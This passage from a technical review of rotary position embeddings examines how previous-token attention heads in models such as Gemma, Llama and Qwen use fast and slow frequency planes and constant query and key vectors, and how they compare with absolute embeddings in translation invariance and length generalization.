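| 1 | 76.5 | 31.0 | 3.3 | 41% |
| 2 | 79.1 | 35.3 | 5.2 | 45% |
| 3 | 102.4 | 18.9 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 4 | 61.3 | 19.7 | 4.2 | 32% |
| 5 | 54.5 | 19.0 | 4.6 | 35% |
| 6 | 56.6 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 31% |
| 7 | 57.2 | 13.7 | 3.1 | 24% |

Barbero and colleagues consider Gemma's solution strikingly similar to their own. The numbers for head 5 support this well, but in head 8 the query and the previous key are still 63 to 79 degrees apart. The percentages are only approximate, because the data give one limit per position and the keys of the current and previous tokens can differ in length.

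The researchers attribute the larger gap to the difficulty of learning a separate rotation for every plane. Variation between tokens could also explain it. If the constant part made up a third of the squared length of both vectors, even perfect phases would give an average score of only about a third of the limit. Comparing the phase in each plane with that plane's frequency would distinguish between the two explanations.

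Head 8 attends far more to the previous token than to the current one, even though the alignment is imperfect. The difference between their scores before softmax is smallest at position 7, where the previous token scores 10.6 higher and so gets about 40,000 times as much attention.

Another head in Gemma provides more direct evidence of constant vectors. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-text marker. In one slow plane, with a frequency of about 0.0002, all tokens except the marker have nearly the same query, $(-4.1, 11.3)$, and key, $(11.2, -3.5)$. The dot product of this query and key is −85.5, while the dot product of the same query with the marker's key is 24.9. After division by 16, these products lower the score of ordinary tokens by 5.3 and raise the marker's by 1.6.

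The plane turns only about a quarter of a circle over Gemma's 8,000-token context, so the marker keeps its advantage throughout. When an apostrophe is one token back, the fastest planes help raise its score to about 7, compared with the marker's 2, so it gets roughly 150 times as much attention.

### Does the score have to fall with distance?

The designers of RoPE argued that it makes scores decay as tokens get farther apart, and many later papers repeat the claim. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026), for example, uses it to explain why models that read images pay less attention to them as their answers get longer. The argument rests on an upper bound of the form

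$$\big|q^\top R_{j-i}\,k\big| \le C \sum_{n=1}^{d/2} \Big|\sum_{f=1}^{n} e^{\mathrm{i}\,\omega_f (i-j)}\Big|,$$

where the $\mathrm{i}$ in front of $\omega_f$ is the imaginary unit and $C$ depends on the query and key. The right-hand side tends to shrink with distance because the waves drift out of step. *Beyond Sequential Distance* concludes that the score itself must decay.

This doesn't follow, because a score can rise while remaining below a falling limit. The constant-vector construction with $r = 1{,}000$ satisfies the inequality, but its score is highest 1,000 tokens back. Barbero and colleagues make the same objection more generally by proving that any distance can have the highest attention. They also proved that if queries and keys are independent random vectors from a standard normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance. In their simulations, scores fell with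 distance when every entry of the query and key was 1, but not when the vectors were random.

Even when the average score is zero, the score for matching tokens can decay with distance. *CoPE* (2026) finds that a key similar to the query has an expected advantage over a random key proportional to $\sum_f \cos(\omega_f(i-j))$, which oscillates but generally falls with distance. *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning* (2026) derives a roughly logarithmic decline in the expected score under similar conditions. Each tenfold increase in distance lowers the expected score by about a quarter of its initial value with a base of 10,000, and by about 18 per cent with Llama 3's base of 500,000.

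These results are compatible. The sum in *CoPE* is the fixed-offset kernel with $r = 0$ and equal weights, so it peaks at the current token. Other phases move the peak to another offset, and the score falls on both sides of it. RoPE therefore favours nearby tokens only when a head's queries and keys are already aligned before rotation, as is likely in a head that looks for similar content.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) also finds decay in heads that use only slow planes, though it is much weaker than the decay caused by a mask that penalises distance directly. Over several layers, the causal mask counteracts this decay by increasing the influence of early tokens.

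A built-in decay can prevent heads from selecting some fixed offsets. ALiBi, for example, is an encoding that reduces every score by an amount proportional to distance. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, models with ALiBi handled long sequences when the target was at offset 1 but failed when it was at offset 2, while rotary models selected both. ALiBi's penalty grows linearly with distance, so it creates no peak at offset 2, and ALiBi has no phase that could move a peak there.

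Decay may not be the main benefit of RoPE, because a model can perform about as well without part of it. Barbero and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 2B from scratch with the slowest quarter of the planes unrotated, so that the contribution of those planes no longer changed with distance. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell slightly on Wikipedia, from 4.463 to 4.441, and stayed almost the same on a collection of instructions. The improvement is too small to prove much by itself, but the models evidently didn't need the decay from those planes in contexts of 8,000 tokens.

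## Which frequencies and inputs trained rotary heads rely on

Measurements in trained language models suggest that previous-token heads use a nearly constant query and a nearly constant key, and depend mostly on fast planes. Heads with longer offsets are much less selective.

### How much attention goes to one offset

Cheng and colleagues call a head slash-dominant if its average attention at one offset passes 0.1. The table gives the highest average that any head reached in each of their three models.

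| Offset | Gemma | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

No head gives most of its attention to offset 2 or beyond. Heads that pass the threshold at these offsets tend to pass at several. Ten of the 11 heads that pass at offset 3 also pass at offset 2, and all five that pass at offset 4 also pass at offset 3. Gemma's L0H1 passes at every offset from 1 to 4. These heads spread their attention over a few nearby tokens, so only the strongest heads at offsets 0 and 1 are strictly fixed-offset heads.

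The architecture doesn't explain this, because a rotary head can pick out offset 2 as sharply as offset 1. Attending to offset 2 is presumably less useful for the training task. Cheng's team did not search offsets from 5 to 499 because they thought it would be too hard to distinguish attention to a fixed distance from attention to related words nearby.

Gemma's strongest first-layer heads are L0H4 at offset 0 and L0H7 at offset 1. They are probably the heads that Barbero and colleagues call 5 and 8, since Cheng's team counts from zero. When random tokens replace real text, L0H7's average rises from 0.90 to almost 1. Other previous-token heads rise much more, with Gemma's L19H13 going from 0.36 to 0.74 and Llama's L1H20 from 0.33 to 0.75. So in real text, something about the content draws much of their attention away from the previous token.

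### How nearly constant the queries and keys are

To measure how much a head's queries vary before RoPE rotates them, Cheng and colleagues calculated the share of the queries' total squared length that lies along a single direction. The share is 1 if all the queries are multiples of one vector. They did the same for keys, also before rotation.

In each model, the main direction of the queries, the keys or both held more than 90 per cent of their squared length, on average over the slash-dominant heads. The vectors' lengths also varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 12 per cent of the mean. The token vectors entering the strongest of these heads varied far more in direction. Their main direction held only 17 to 46 per cent of their squared length, and it took at least 155 dimensions to account for 95 per cent of it.

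For Gemma's L0H7, the share is 0.89 for queries and 0.94 for keys, and two dimensions hold 95 per cent of each. This is close to the constant-vector design. Qwen's L21H15 also attends to the previous token. Its share is 0.96 for queries but only 0.71 for keys, and it takes 33 dimensions to hold 95 per cent of the keys.

Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that only RoPE creates differences between the scores of different tokens is a good approximation for L0H7 but too strong for L21H15. Even with a constant query, variation in the keys affects the score through the term $m_Q^\top R_{j-i}\,\tilde k_j$, which depends on the attended token. This variation has little effect only if it lies mostly in directions where the query is small.

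The team also ran the whole vocabulary through the first layer to find where the constant part comes from. In Gemma and Llama, the token vectors lie roughly on a cone, meaning they all make about the same angle with a common axis. The query and key weights amplify the component along that axis and suppress most of the rest. In Qwen, the constant part comes mainly from the query and key biases. Without the biases, the largest component in head L0H6 holds an average of only 26 per cent of a query's squared length and 17 per cent of a key's. With them, the largest component holds 91 per cent for queries and 99.9 per cent for keys. Trained models therefore use both sources of constant vectors that the theory allows.

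### Which planes produce the peak

Cheng and colleagues then tested the planes by switching off some of the rotations. Llama and Qwen heads have 64 planes, which they divided into a fast band (planes 1 to 21), a middle band (22 to 42) and a slow band (43 to 64). In each run they left six planes from one band unrotated and again measured the average attention at the head's offset.

If queries and keys are constant, an unrotated plane adds the same amount to every token's score, and the softmax cancels it. The test therefore removes the positional contribution of those planes but keeps any contribution from content.

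| Head | Offset | Original | Six fast planes off | Six middle planes off | Six slow planes off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama L0H2 | 1 | 0.560 | 0.114 | 0.530 | 0.557 |
| Llama L14H26 | 1 | 0.516 | 0.077 | 0.509 | 0.515 |
| Llama L1H21 | 2 | 0.165 | 0.006 | 0.164 | 0.168 |
| Qwen L21H15 | 1 | 0.699 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.693 |
| Qwen L0H6 | 1 | 0.655 | 0.120 | 0.558 | 0.647 |
| Gemma L0H7 | 1 | 0.904 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
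| Gemma L19H13 | 1 | 0.364 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Gemma L0H1 | 2 | 0.302 | 0.085 | 0.072 | 0.072 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that high and medium frequencies matter more than low ones. For previous-token heads in Llama and Qwen, the difference in importance between high and medium frequencies is much larger than that between medium and low. The three strongest such heads in each model keep 11 to 20 per cent of their original average without the six fast planes, 85 to 99 per cent without the middle ones, and at least 98 per cent without the slow ones.

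The bands' rotation speeds explain this. With Llama 3's base of 500,000, the fast band runs from 1 to 0.017 radians per token, the middle band from 0.013 to 0.00022, and the slow band from 0.00018 to 0.0000025. One token from the peak, the fastest plane in the middle band has lost less than 0.01 per cent of its height, so the middle band can't separate the previous token from its neighbours. It can lower the scores of distant tokens, since the same plane has lost 78 per cent of its height 100 tokens from the peak. The slowest plane of all turns by only 0.015 radians over a text of 6,000 tokens.

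Gemma's results are harder to interpret. L0H7 depends on the fast planes as expected, but for the other Gemma heads listed at offsets 1 to 4, the average changes by about the same amount whichever band loses its rotations. L19H13 falls to 0.282 in all three runs. Three different sets of planes are unlikely to be equally important to three decimal places, so something else probably differed between the original run and the altered ones. A repeat with all the rotations in place would show whether it did.

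### Faint lines hundreds of tokens back

Cheng and colleagues searched offsets from 500 to 5,000 with a lower threshold and found faint diagonals only in Llama and Qwen. The strongest one they measured is in Qwen's L6H2, which gives an average of 0.0075 of its attention to the token 2,294 places back. Turning off fast planes weakened these distant diagonals too, while turning off middle planes had little or no effect.

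Some of these lines probably repeat a peak at offset 1. L6H2 is also a previous-token head by the 0.1 threshold, and its fastest plane turns by 1 radian per token. This plane makes 365 full turns in 2,293.4 tokens, so if it peaks at offset 1, it peaks again at offset 2,294.4.

Another previous-token head, Qwen's L24H0, makes the pattern clearer. It passes the lower threshold at twelve distant offsets, which form six adjacent pairs.

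| Offsets of the faint lines | Full turns of the fastest plane | Predicted echo of offset 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 880, 881 | 140 | 880.6 |
| 1,025, 1,026 | 163 | 1,025.2 |
| 1,414, 1,415 | 225 | 1,414.7 |
| 2,294, 2,295 | 365 | 2,294.4 |
| 3,249, 3,250 | 517 | 3,249.4 |
| 3,368, 3,369 | 536 | 3,368.8 |

Each of these pairs has a predicted echo between its two offsets, while a random pair of neighbouring offsets would have one only about 16 per cent of the time. The fastest plane has hundreds of other echoes in this range, so the visible ones are presumably those where the next-fastest planes are also close to their peaks. Any sum of a few cosines produces such near-repeats, so they give no reason to think that the head learned 2,294 because that distance is useful.

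Echoes of offset 1 don't explain all the distant diagonals. Qwen's L0H9, for example, passes at every offset from 912 to 930. That band is three times as wide as one turn of the fastest plane, so slower planes must be responsible for it.

### Why slow planes hold the largest values

Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, found that the planes with the largest queries and keys in Phi-1, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite are mostly slow ones. We might have expected heads to leave slow planes nearly empty, since they contribute so little to the peak.

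He averaged each head's queries and keys separately in every plane, then treated the two averages as constant vectors. Each plane then contributes $|m_Q|\,|m_K|\cos(\omega p-\varphi)$ at distance $p$. Individual vectors vary less in angle in planes where the average vector is longer. This is partly arithmetic, because vectors pointing in many directions average to a short one, but it means the averages describe those planes well.

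Jonasson calls a plane a rotary offset feature if its contribution is lower at every distance within the context length than at distance zero. The word "offset" here refers to a shift in the score, not to a distance between tokens. Two conditions follow for a context of $P$ tokens:

1. The plane must not complete a full turn, or its contribution would return to its starting value. This requires $\omega < 2\pi/P$.
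2. The contribution must begin by falling, so $\varphi$ has to be more than half a turn. As the distance grows, the contribution falls until the query and key point in opposite directions, then rises again and regains its starting value after a rotation of $2(\varphi-\pi)$. Keeping this point beyond the end of the context requires $\varphi > \pi + P\omega/2$.

Under the first condition, the cut-off is 0.0031 radians per token in Phi-1 (context of 2,048 tokens), 0.0015 in Llama-2-7B (4,096 tokens) and 0.00004 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite (configured for 163,840 tokens). Jonasson counted a plane as an outlier if its average key was longer than 6. Only 28 to 31 per cent of planes are slow enough to meet the first condition, but they include 97 per cent of the outliers in Phi-1, 95 per cent in Llama-2-7B and 92 per cent in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

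The second condition is less exact. The angles it requires cover about 35 per cent of a circle. The planes that meet both conditions contain 88, 72 and 66 per cent of the outliers in the three models. Allowing an error of 0.1 radians raises these figures to 94, 84 and 84 per cent.

One head in Phi-1 attends mainly to the current token and the one before it. Its largest plane turns by about 0.001 radians per token and contributes −35 to the score at distance zero, before the usual division by 8. Jonasson recalculated the head's average scores without this plane. Over the first 50 tokens, the scores rose together, which makes no difference after the softmax. Farther back, the faster planes produced high scores at certain distances, which the slow plane had kept down.

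If this plane's phase were exactly at the lower limit, its contribution would fall from −35 to about −67 halfway through the context. After division by 8, the drop is 4, enough to cut attention to an echo there by a factor of more than 50. A slow plane can thus serve the same purpose in a rotary head as a slope in a head with absolute embeddings.

The same plane also lets the head single out special tokens. In a text of more than 800 tokens, only the end-of-text marker and the first newline had keys pointing towards the query in this plane. All the others pointed away, so these two tokens received much of the attention. Barbero and colleagues described a similar arrangement in Gemma's apostrophe head.

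Jonasson's results are compatible with those of Cheng's team because a plane can be large without helping to locate the previous token. The rotation test also leaves the planes' content in place, so a slow plane that raises a marker's score would still raise it without its rotation.

Phi-1's fastest plane is the exception among the outliers. In the heads where this plane is largest, the phase is close to 1 radian, the value that a plane with frequency 1 needs for a peak at offset 1. This is the most direct evidence so far that rotary heads learn the predicted phase, but it covers only one plane. A head that fully followed the constant-vector design would also have a phase of about 0.56 radians in the next plane, 0.32 in the one after that, and so on.

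### Separating position from content

Moving the tokens is a more general way to find out what a head responds to. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) defines a head as positional on a given text if rearranging the earlier tokens leaves the score at each position unchanged, and as symbolic if each token keeps its own score in any position.

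They proved that a head can't do both unless it gives all the earlier tokens the same score. Let $s(k, j)$ be the score that token $k$ would receive at position $j$. The actual scores are then $s(j,j)$, and for a randomly chosen pair $j$ and $k$,

$$\operatorname{Var}\big[s(j,j)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(s(k,j)-s(j,j))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(s(j,k)-s(j,j))^2\big].$$

The first term on the right is zero for a positional head, and the second is zero for a symbolic one. The proof compares two actual scores, $s(j,j)$ and $s(k,k)$, by changing first the token and then the position. If neither change affects the score, the two scores must be equal.

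A head can be positional without attending at a fixed offset. It may attend to the third token after the query in one text and the tenth in another, as long as this does not depend on what those tokens are.

For trained models, Urrutia and colleagues replaced the exact definitions with two scores between 0 and 1. They gave Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2 models a list of 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. They then swapped pairs of sentences and measured whether the last token's attention stayed in place or moved with the sentences. In Gemma 2 2B, early layers were mostly positional and later ones more symbolic.

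They also calculated the two scores separately for every plane. The slow planes behaved symbolically, and somewhat faster ones behaved positionally. The fastest planes often scored high on both, which indicates nearly uniform attention. This last result seems to conflict with the rotation test, in which the fastest planes mattered most.

The way Urrutia and colleagues averaged the attention probably explains the difference. They took the mean over each sentence, which is around six tokens long, and a plane with a frequency of 1 radian per token repeats every 6.3 tokens. Averaging such a wave over six tokens removes about 95 per cent of it, so the fastest planes would look uniform even in a perfect previous-token head. The measurement also excludes attention to the previous token, because the token before the last one is in the prompt's unfinished answer, not in any of the swapped sentences.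 The scores are therefore useful for studying attention across a long list but provide little evidence about short fixed offsets.

### Giving a head only one frequency

Urrutia and colleagues tested whether a head needs particular frequencies by training models with one layer, one head and a single plane. Each model saw 32 tokens and a query. In the index task, the query was a number and the model had to return the symbol at that position. In the retrieval task, the query was a symbol and the model had to find the number attached to it. The researchers trained a separate model at each of ten frequencies, from 0 to 0.19 radians per token.

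As the theory predicts, models with very low frequencies did poorly on the index task, and models with higher ones did poorly on retrieval. At the lowest nonzero frequency, 0.00095 radians per token, the plane turns by only 0.03 radians over the whole text. With a weight of 1, the scores of all positions would differ by less than 0.0005. Any rotation interferes with retrieval, because the same symbol should match equally well at every distance.

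The trained index models learned a solution much like the constant-vector design. Their keys all pointed in nearly the same direction, while the query's angle depended on the number it contained. The query therefore set the phase, which determined where the score peaked. A previous-token head needs only one phase, so its query can be constant too. In one plane of a head in Gemma 2 2B, the queries and keys were arranged similarly.

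When frequencies were too low for the index task, accuracy was worst in the middle of the text, where the target has close competitors on both sides. Accuracy was worst at the ends when frequencies were too high for retrieval. This is because a head can set its query to match a symbol exactly at only one distance, and choosing the middle distance keeps the largest error as small as possible.

A third task required both abilities. The query symbol occurred twice, and the model had to return the number attached to the later occurrence. Models with a single plane failed, but those with one unrotated plane and one slowly rotating plane succeeded. The unrotated plane can match the symbol while the rotating plane adds a small preference for recent tokens.

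These experiments show that frequency affects what a single head can learn. They don't show how a large model would adapt if it lost some of its planes, because the models tested were tiny and had restricted frequencies from the start.

The words "high" and "low" also cover different ranges in the three studies.

| Study and model | Band | Radians per token | Tokens per full turn |
|---|---|---|---|
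| Cheng and colleagues, Llama 3 | High | 1 to 0.017 | 6 to 380 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Llama 3 | Medium | 0.013 to 0.00022 | 470 to 28,000 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Llama 3 | Low | 0.00018 or less | 34,000 or more |
| Jonasson, Phi-1 | Low, with most outliers | 0.0018 to 0.00018 | 3,500 to 35,000 |
| Urrutia and colleagues, one-plane models | All non-zero frequencies tested | 0.19 to 0.00095 | 33 to 6,600 |

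Almost all of Jonasson's low band would count as medium in the study by Cheng's team. The highest frequency in the one-plane models is less than a fifth of the 1 radian per token that a previous-token head can use. That frequency was high enough for the index task because the text was only 33 tokens long, and a faster plane would have repeated within the text.

### What training can be shown to produce

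Cheng and colleagues also proved that gradient descent can create a previous-token head in a simplified two-layer model with one head per layer. The model reads a list of inputs, each followed by its label, and must predict the label of a final input. The labels are a linear function of the inputs, and this function changes from one list to the next. The task requires an induction circuit, in which the first head attends from each label to the input just before it.

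The first head starts with no preference for any position. By the end of the first stage of training, it gives the previous token at least $1-\epsilon_1$ of its attention, where $\epsilon_1$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a text of $N$ tokens. The second head then learns to match inputs. By the same argument, if each label came $k$ places after its input instead of one, the first head would learn to attend $k$ tokens back.

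Two assumptions limit how far this result applies to language models. Every token vector contains the same constant part, and the first head's query and key weights can read only that part, so its queries and keys are constant from the start. The theorem shows that training can find the right phases, but it doesn't explain why training would make the head ignore content.

The other assumption concerns the frequencies. The cosines of the planes that the first head uses must add up to a pulse, which is high at zero and almost flat everywhere else:

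$$\Big|\sum_f \cos(\omega_f x) - C_1\,\delta_0(x) - C_2\Big| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all whole numbers } |x| \le N .$$

Here $\delta_0(x)$ is 1 at $x=0$ and 0 elsewhere, $C_1$ is the height of the pulse, and $\epsilon$ can be at most a constant times $C_1/N$. Cheng and colleagues plotted this sum for the most active planes in Gemma, Llama and Qwen and judged that real models satisfy the condition.

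Standard RoPE frequencies can't satisfy it in long texts, because none of them exceeds 1 radian. For any such frequency,

$$1-\cos 2\omega = 2(1+\cos\omega)(1-\cos\omega) \ge 3.08\,(1-\cos\omega).$$

The sum therefore falls at least three times as far two places from the peak as one place away, whereas a pulse would fall equally far at both, so $\epsilon$ must be at least a quarter of $C_1$, however many planes the head uses. A previous-token head needs only a clear peak, not a flat pulse. Gradient descent may well reach the same result with standard frequencies, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

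## Learned and built-in rotations compared

A head that matches absolute position vectors and a head with rotary embeddings can have the same positional kernel. They differ in how much of the kernel they have to learn and in how well they preserve it when a text starts at a different position or gets longer.

| | Absolute embeddings | Rotary embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the offset | The query–key map, which rotates position vectors | The phases between the head's query and key |
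| Translation invariance | Approximate, and dependent on training | Exact, apart from rounding errors |
| What the head must learn | A scaled rotation in each plane | A nearly constant query and key, with the right phase in each plane |
| Past the training length | Learned vectors run out, and sinusoidal ones continue without training | Angles continue, but slow planes reach values outside the training range |

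### Moving the starting position

One way to test a whole model for translation invariance is to change the position numbers without changing the text. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* with eleven pretrained models that use learned absolute embeddings. With a shift of 100, a sentence gets the vectors for positions 101, 102 and so on, so the distances between its tokens stay the same. They kept any start marker at its usual position because moving it made the results much worse.

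In the first test, a model had to give the grammatical sentence in each pair a lower perplexity than the ungrammatical one. Every model family except RoBERTa, a text encoder, did much worse after a shift. In GPT-2, more than 70 per cent of sentences had their lowest perplexity with no shift. On six other tasks, shifts worsened most results for OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and the larger models were no more robust.

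These drops don't show that individual heads lost track of the previous token. In ordinary training, a token at position 300 has about 300 tokens before it, but the shifted sentences had almost nothing before them. In GPT-2, early heads that average over the preceding tokens may supply a second position signal, which would conflict with the position vectors after the shift. Sinha and colleagues suspect a mismatch of this kind. The milder result in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* is compatible with their result, because the most likely next token can stay the same while perplexity rises.

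*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) tests heads directly by computing $p_i^\top M p_j$ for all pairs of positions and measuring how much the scores vary along each diagonal. In five small models trained on tasks such as sorting and copying, most heads showed very little variation. One head had a variance of about 8, so scores at the same offset typically differed from their average by about 2.8, but it still gave the previous token about 0.8 of its attention wherever the text started. Much of the variation must have either shifted all the scores in a row of the matrix equally or affected tokens that received little attention anyway.

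GPT-2 small also showed approximate invariance in this test, even though it was not trained with random position shifts as the small models were. The paper conjectures that ordinary language has an effect similar to these shifts, because grammar depends little on where a sentence appears in a text. The test is less informative for GPT-2's later heads because they read a processed version of position instead of the original vectors.

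*Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) compares absolute and rotary models when padding shifts token positions. Servers process texts in batches and pad the shorter ones with dummy tokens. If the padding goes on the left and is included in the position numbers, adding ten dummy tokens raises every real token's position by ten. The attention mask hides the dummy tokens, so nothing else changes.

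In text classifiers built on GPT-2's architecture, a change in padding altered 35,591 of 176,778 predicted labels, or 20 per cent. It altered none of 29,463 labels in Qwen3, which has rotary embeddings. The researchers then trained GPT-2 classifiers with position numbers that counted only real tokens. Padding now altered none of 25,986 labels, but it altered 5,769 when the researchers counted padding tokens again in the same models. This is good evidence that the position numbers caused the changes.

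If the GPT-2 classifiers' training texts were all padded on the left to one fixed width, the last token always had the same position, so training may have done little to make the classifiers translation-invariant. The 20 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-2 behaves on ordinary text.

Kasa and colleagues also proved when a shift can't matter. The main condition is that every positional contribution $\Phi$ to the computation satisfies

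$$\Phi(i+s,\, j+s) = \Phi(i, j)$$

for a shift of $s$. RoPE meets this condition whatever the weights are. The first layer's scores stay the same, so its outputs do too, and the same argument then applies to each later layer. A learned table of position vectors meets it only if training happens to produce suitable vectors and weights.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic. In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) shifted the positions of 50 texts of 4,096 tokens each in LLaMA-2-7B. Attention changed slightly when the model used BFloat16, a compact number format common in training, but not when it used the more precise Float32. BFloat16 keeps about eight binary digits, so rounding can change a number by up to 0.4 per cent. The model rotates queries and keys precisely but rounds them before taking the dot product, and the rounding error depends on each vector's absolute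 angle.

Most of the change was in attention to the first token, and the other tokens kept their relative scores. Rounding should therefore have little effect on a previous-token head, except near the start of a text.

### Texts longer than those in training

GPT-2 has 1,024 learned position vectors, so it has none for a 1,025th position. *A Circular Argument* (2025) gives this limit as a reason to prefer a formula over a learned vector for each position. It adds that learned vectors take so much memory that they are practical only in the first layer. Rotary embeddings act in every layer, so position information doesn't have to survive the changes that earlier layers make to the token vectors.

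Sinusoidal vectors exist for any position, but a model may not have been trained on the later ones. Kiyono and colleagues trained translation models on sentences of at most 50 tokens and tested them on a set that included longer ones. The ordinary model had a BLEU score of 29.22. Random shifts of up to 500 positions during training raised it to 29.80, close to the 29.86 of a model that encoded relative distances directly. The shifts trained the model on later position vectors and also made absolute position less informative, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

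*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* shows by construction that training every position vector does not guarantee that a model will work on longer texts. Suppose a model has $n$ position vectors and is trained on texts of up to $n/2$ tokens, starting at any position. One head attends one token back in the first three quarters of the positions and two back in the last quarter. Another attends two back in the first quarter and one back everywhere else. No training text reaches both the first and the last quarter, so at least one head attends to the previous token throughout each text. A later layer can use whichever head is correct, and the model copies repeated text perfectly. On a text of length $n$, neither head is correct throughout, and copying fails. A translation-invariant head could not fail in this way.

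A rotary head avoids this problem because the angle between neighbouring tokens is the same at position 10,000 as at position 10. But 18 of the 64 planes in each LLaMA-2-7B head turn too slowly to complete a circle within the training length of 4,096 tokens, so at greater distances they reach angles that never occurred in training. The previous token's score stays the same, but slow planes that kept the scores of distant tokens low may no longer do so.

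According to Wang and colleagues, developers therefore often adjust the frequencies so that longer distances fall within the trained range of angles, and then train the model a little more. The choice of adjustment matters for a previous-token head. If we divide all position numbers by 4, a plane with phase $\omega$ contributes

$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\omega (i-j)}{4} - \omega\big),$$

which peaks at offset 4. The head has to learn new phases before it can find the previous token again. Raising RoPE's base slows the slow planes while leaving the fastest at 1 radian per token, so it disturbs the peak much less.

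### A measure of rotation in the query–key map

In a preprint of July 2026, Li looked for signs of rotation in the weights of trained heads. The method uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_r$ of the query–key map $M$. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues, because it only stretches or flips space along fixed directions. A rotation has complex ones. Li measured the imaginary share,

$$D = \frac{\sum_r |\operatorname{Im} \lambda_r|}{\sum_r |\lambda_r|}.$$

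Take a scaled rotation of a single plane, with size $a$ and angle $\varphi$. Its two eigenvalues are $a(\cos\varphi \pm \mathrm{i}\sin\varphi)$, where $\mathrm{i}$ is the imaginary unit, so

$$D = \frac{2a\,|\sin\varphi|}{2a} = |\sin\varphi|.$$

$D$ doesn't depend on the matrix's overall scale. It is 0.84 for a rotation by 1 radian, 1 for a quarter turn, and 0 for a symmetric matrix. Random query and key weights give about 0.61, so a high value doesn't by itself indicate a learned rotation.

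Li ranked all the heads in each of seven models by $D$ and took the median percentile of the five strongest previous-token heads.

| Model | Position scheme | Median percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned absolute | 0.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned absolute | 0.23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned absolute | 0.14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 0.26 |
| Pythia-410m | Rotary, a quarter of dimensions | 0.89 |
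| Pythia-1.4B | Rotary, a quarter of dimensions | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | Rotary, all dimensions | 0.79 |

All three rotary models rank above the other four. There are 35 ways to choose three models from seven, so the probability of this result under a random ranking is 1/35, or 0.029. Including a perfect separation in the opposite direction would double it to 0.057. The result also held when Li used the top one, three or ten heads. But the two Pythia models come from one family, so the comparison has fewer than seven independent cases.

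The difference is specific to the strongest heads. Across all the heads in a model, Li measured the correlation between $D$ and attention to the previous token, controlling for the size of the antisymmetric part. It was positive in the three rotary models and also in OPT, GPT-Neo and BLOOM.

### Does a low score rule out rotation?

Li concludes that heads with absolute embeddings find the previous token through a nearly symmetric matching of adjacent position vectors, while rotary heads use rotations. The two main objections to the claim about absolute embeddings are inferences, not published findings. The first is based on the algebra of rotations and the second on Yedidia's experiments on GPT-2.

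The first objection is that a one-step rotation of a slow wave is nearly symmetric, as its split into two parts showed earlier. If GPT-2's helix makes ten turns over 1,024 positions, a one-step rotation of it has $D = 0.06$. Even the 32-wave kernel, which picks out the previous token sharply, has an average $|\sin\omega|$ of only 0.12. Its map consists entirely of one-step rotations, yet it scores far below a random map. We would therefore expect a low percentile from a head that rotates position vectors by one step.

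The second objection is to Li's choice of heads. One of the five counted in GPT-2 is L4H11, at the 22nd percentile. Yedidia's experiments suggest that it relies more on signals from earlier heads than on position vectors. If so, we can learn little from its query–key map about how a model matches positions.

BLOOM's result supports the same conclusion. BLOOM uses ALiBi and has no position vectors, so its previous-token heads can't be matching the vectors of adjacent positions, yet their percentile is similar to those of the absolute-embedding models. Li takes this as support, because under ALiBi the query–key map doesn't have to handle position. It also means that we can't tell from a low percentile whether a head matches position vectors.

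The slope method, in which scores rise towards later tokens, uses a quarter turn, for which $D$ is 1. The low percentiles therefore suggest that quarter turns don't dominate these maps, although part of a head's slope can come from its query bias, which $M$ does not include.

High values in rotary models are hard to interpret too. Suppose a head reads a direction $u$ shared by all token vectors and turns it into a constant query $q$ and key $c$. Then $W_Q = q u^\top$ and $W_K = c u^\top$, so

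$$M = W_Q^\top W_K = (q \cdot c)\, u u^\top .$$

This matrix is symmetric whatever the phases are. An ideal rotary previous-token head would therefore have $D = 0$, because RoPE applies the rotation after these weights are applied.

The high percentiles must result from lower values in the other heads. In the rotary models, the previous-token heads stay near the random value, while the median head has fallen to between 0.40 and 0.45. Training may put little pressure on heads that ignore content to organise the weights that would compare it, leaving those weights close to random. To test whether $D$ reflects the phases, Li controlled for how each head uses them. This weakened the link between $D$ and previous-token attention by 38 to 98 per cent, but in the Pythia models, randomly re-pairing the rotated dimensions still weakened it by about a third.

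### Removing the sine component

Li's experiment on the phases themselves is more informative. As with sinusoidal embeddings, the score in each plane splits into a cosine term and a sine term, and only the sine term distinguishes earlier tokens from later ones. Li removed the sine term from every plane of one head at a time.

In a head that follows the constant-vector design, this also moves the peak. With weights $a_f$, the current token's lead over the previous token becomes

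$$\sum_f a_f \cos\omega_f\,(1-\cos\omega_f),$$

which is always positive because no standard frequency exceeds 1 radian. In a 32-wave head with a weight of 4.9 on each wave, the lead is 3.7. The current token would then get about 42 times as much attention as the previous one.

Li tried this on every head in the three rotary models and measured the loss on text that an induction circuit should predict. The table shows the head with the largest effect in each model.

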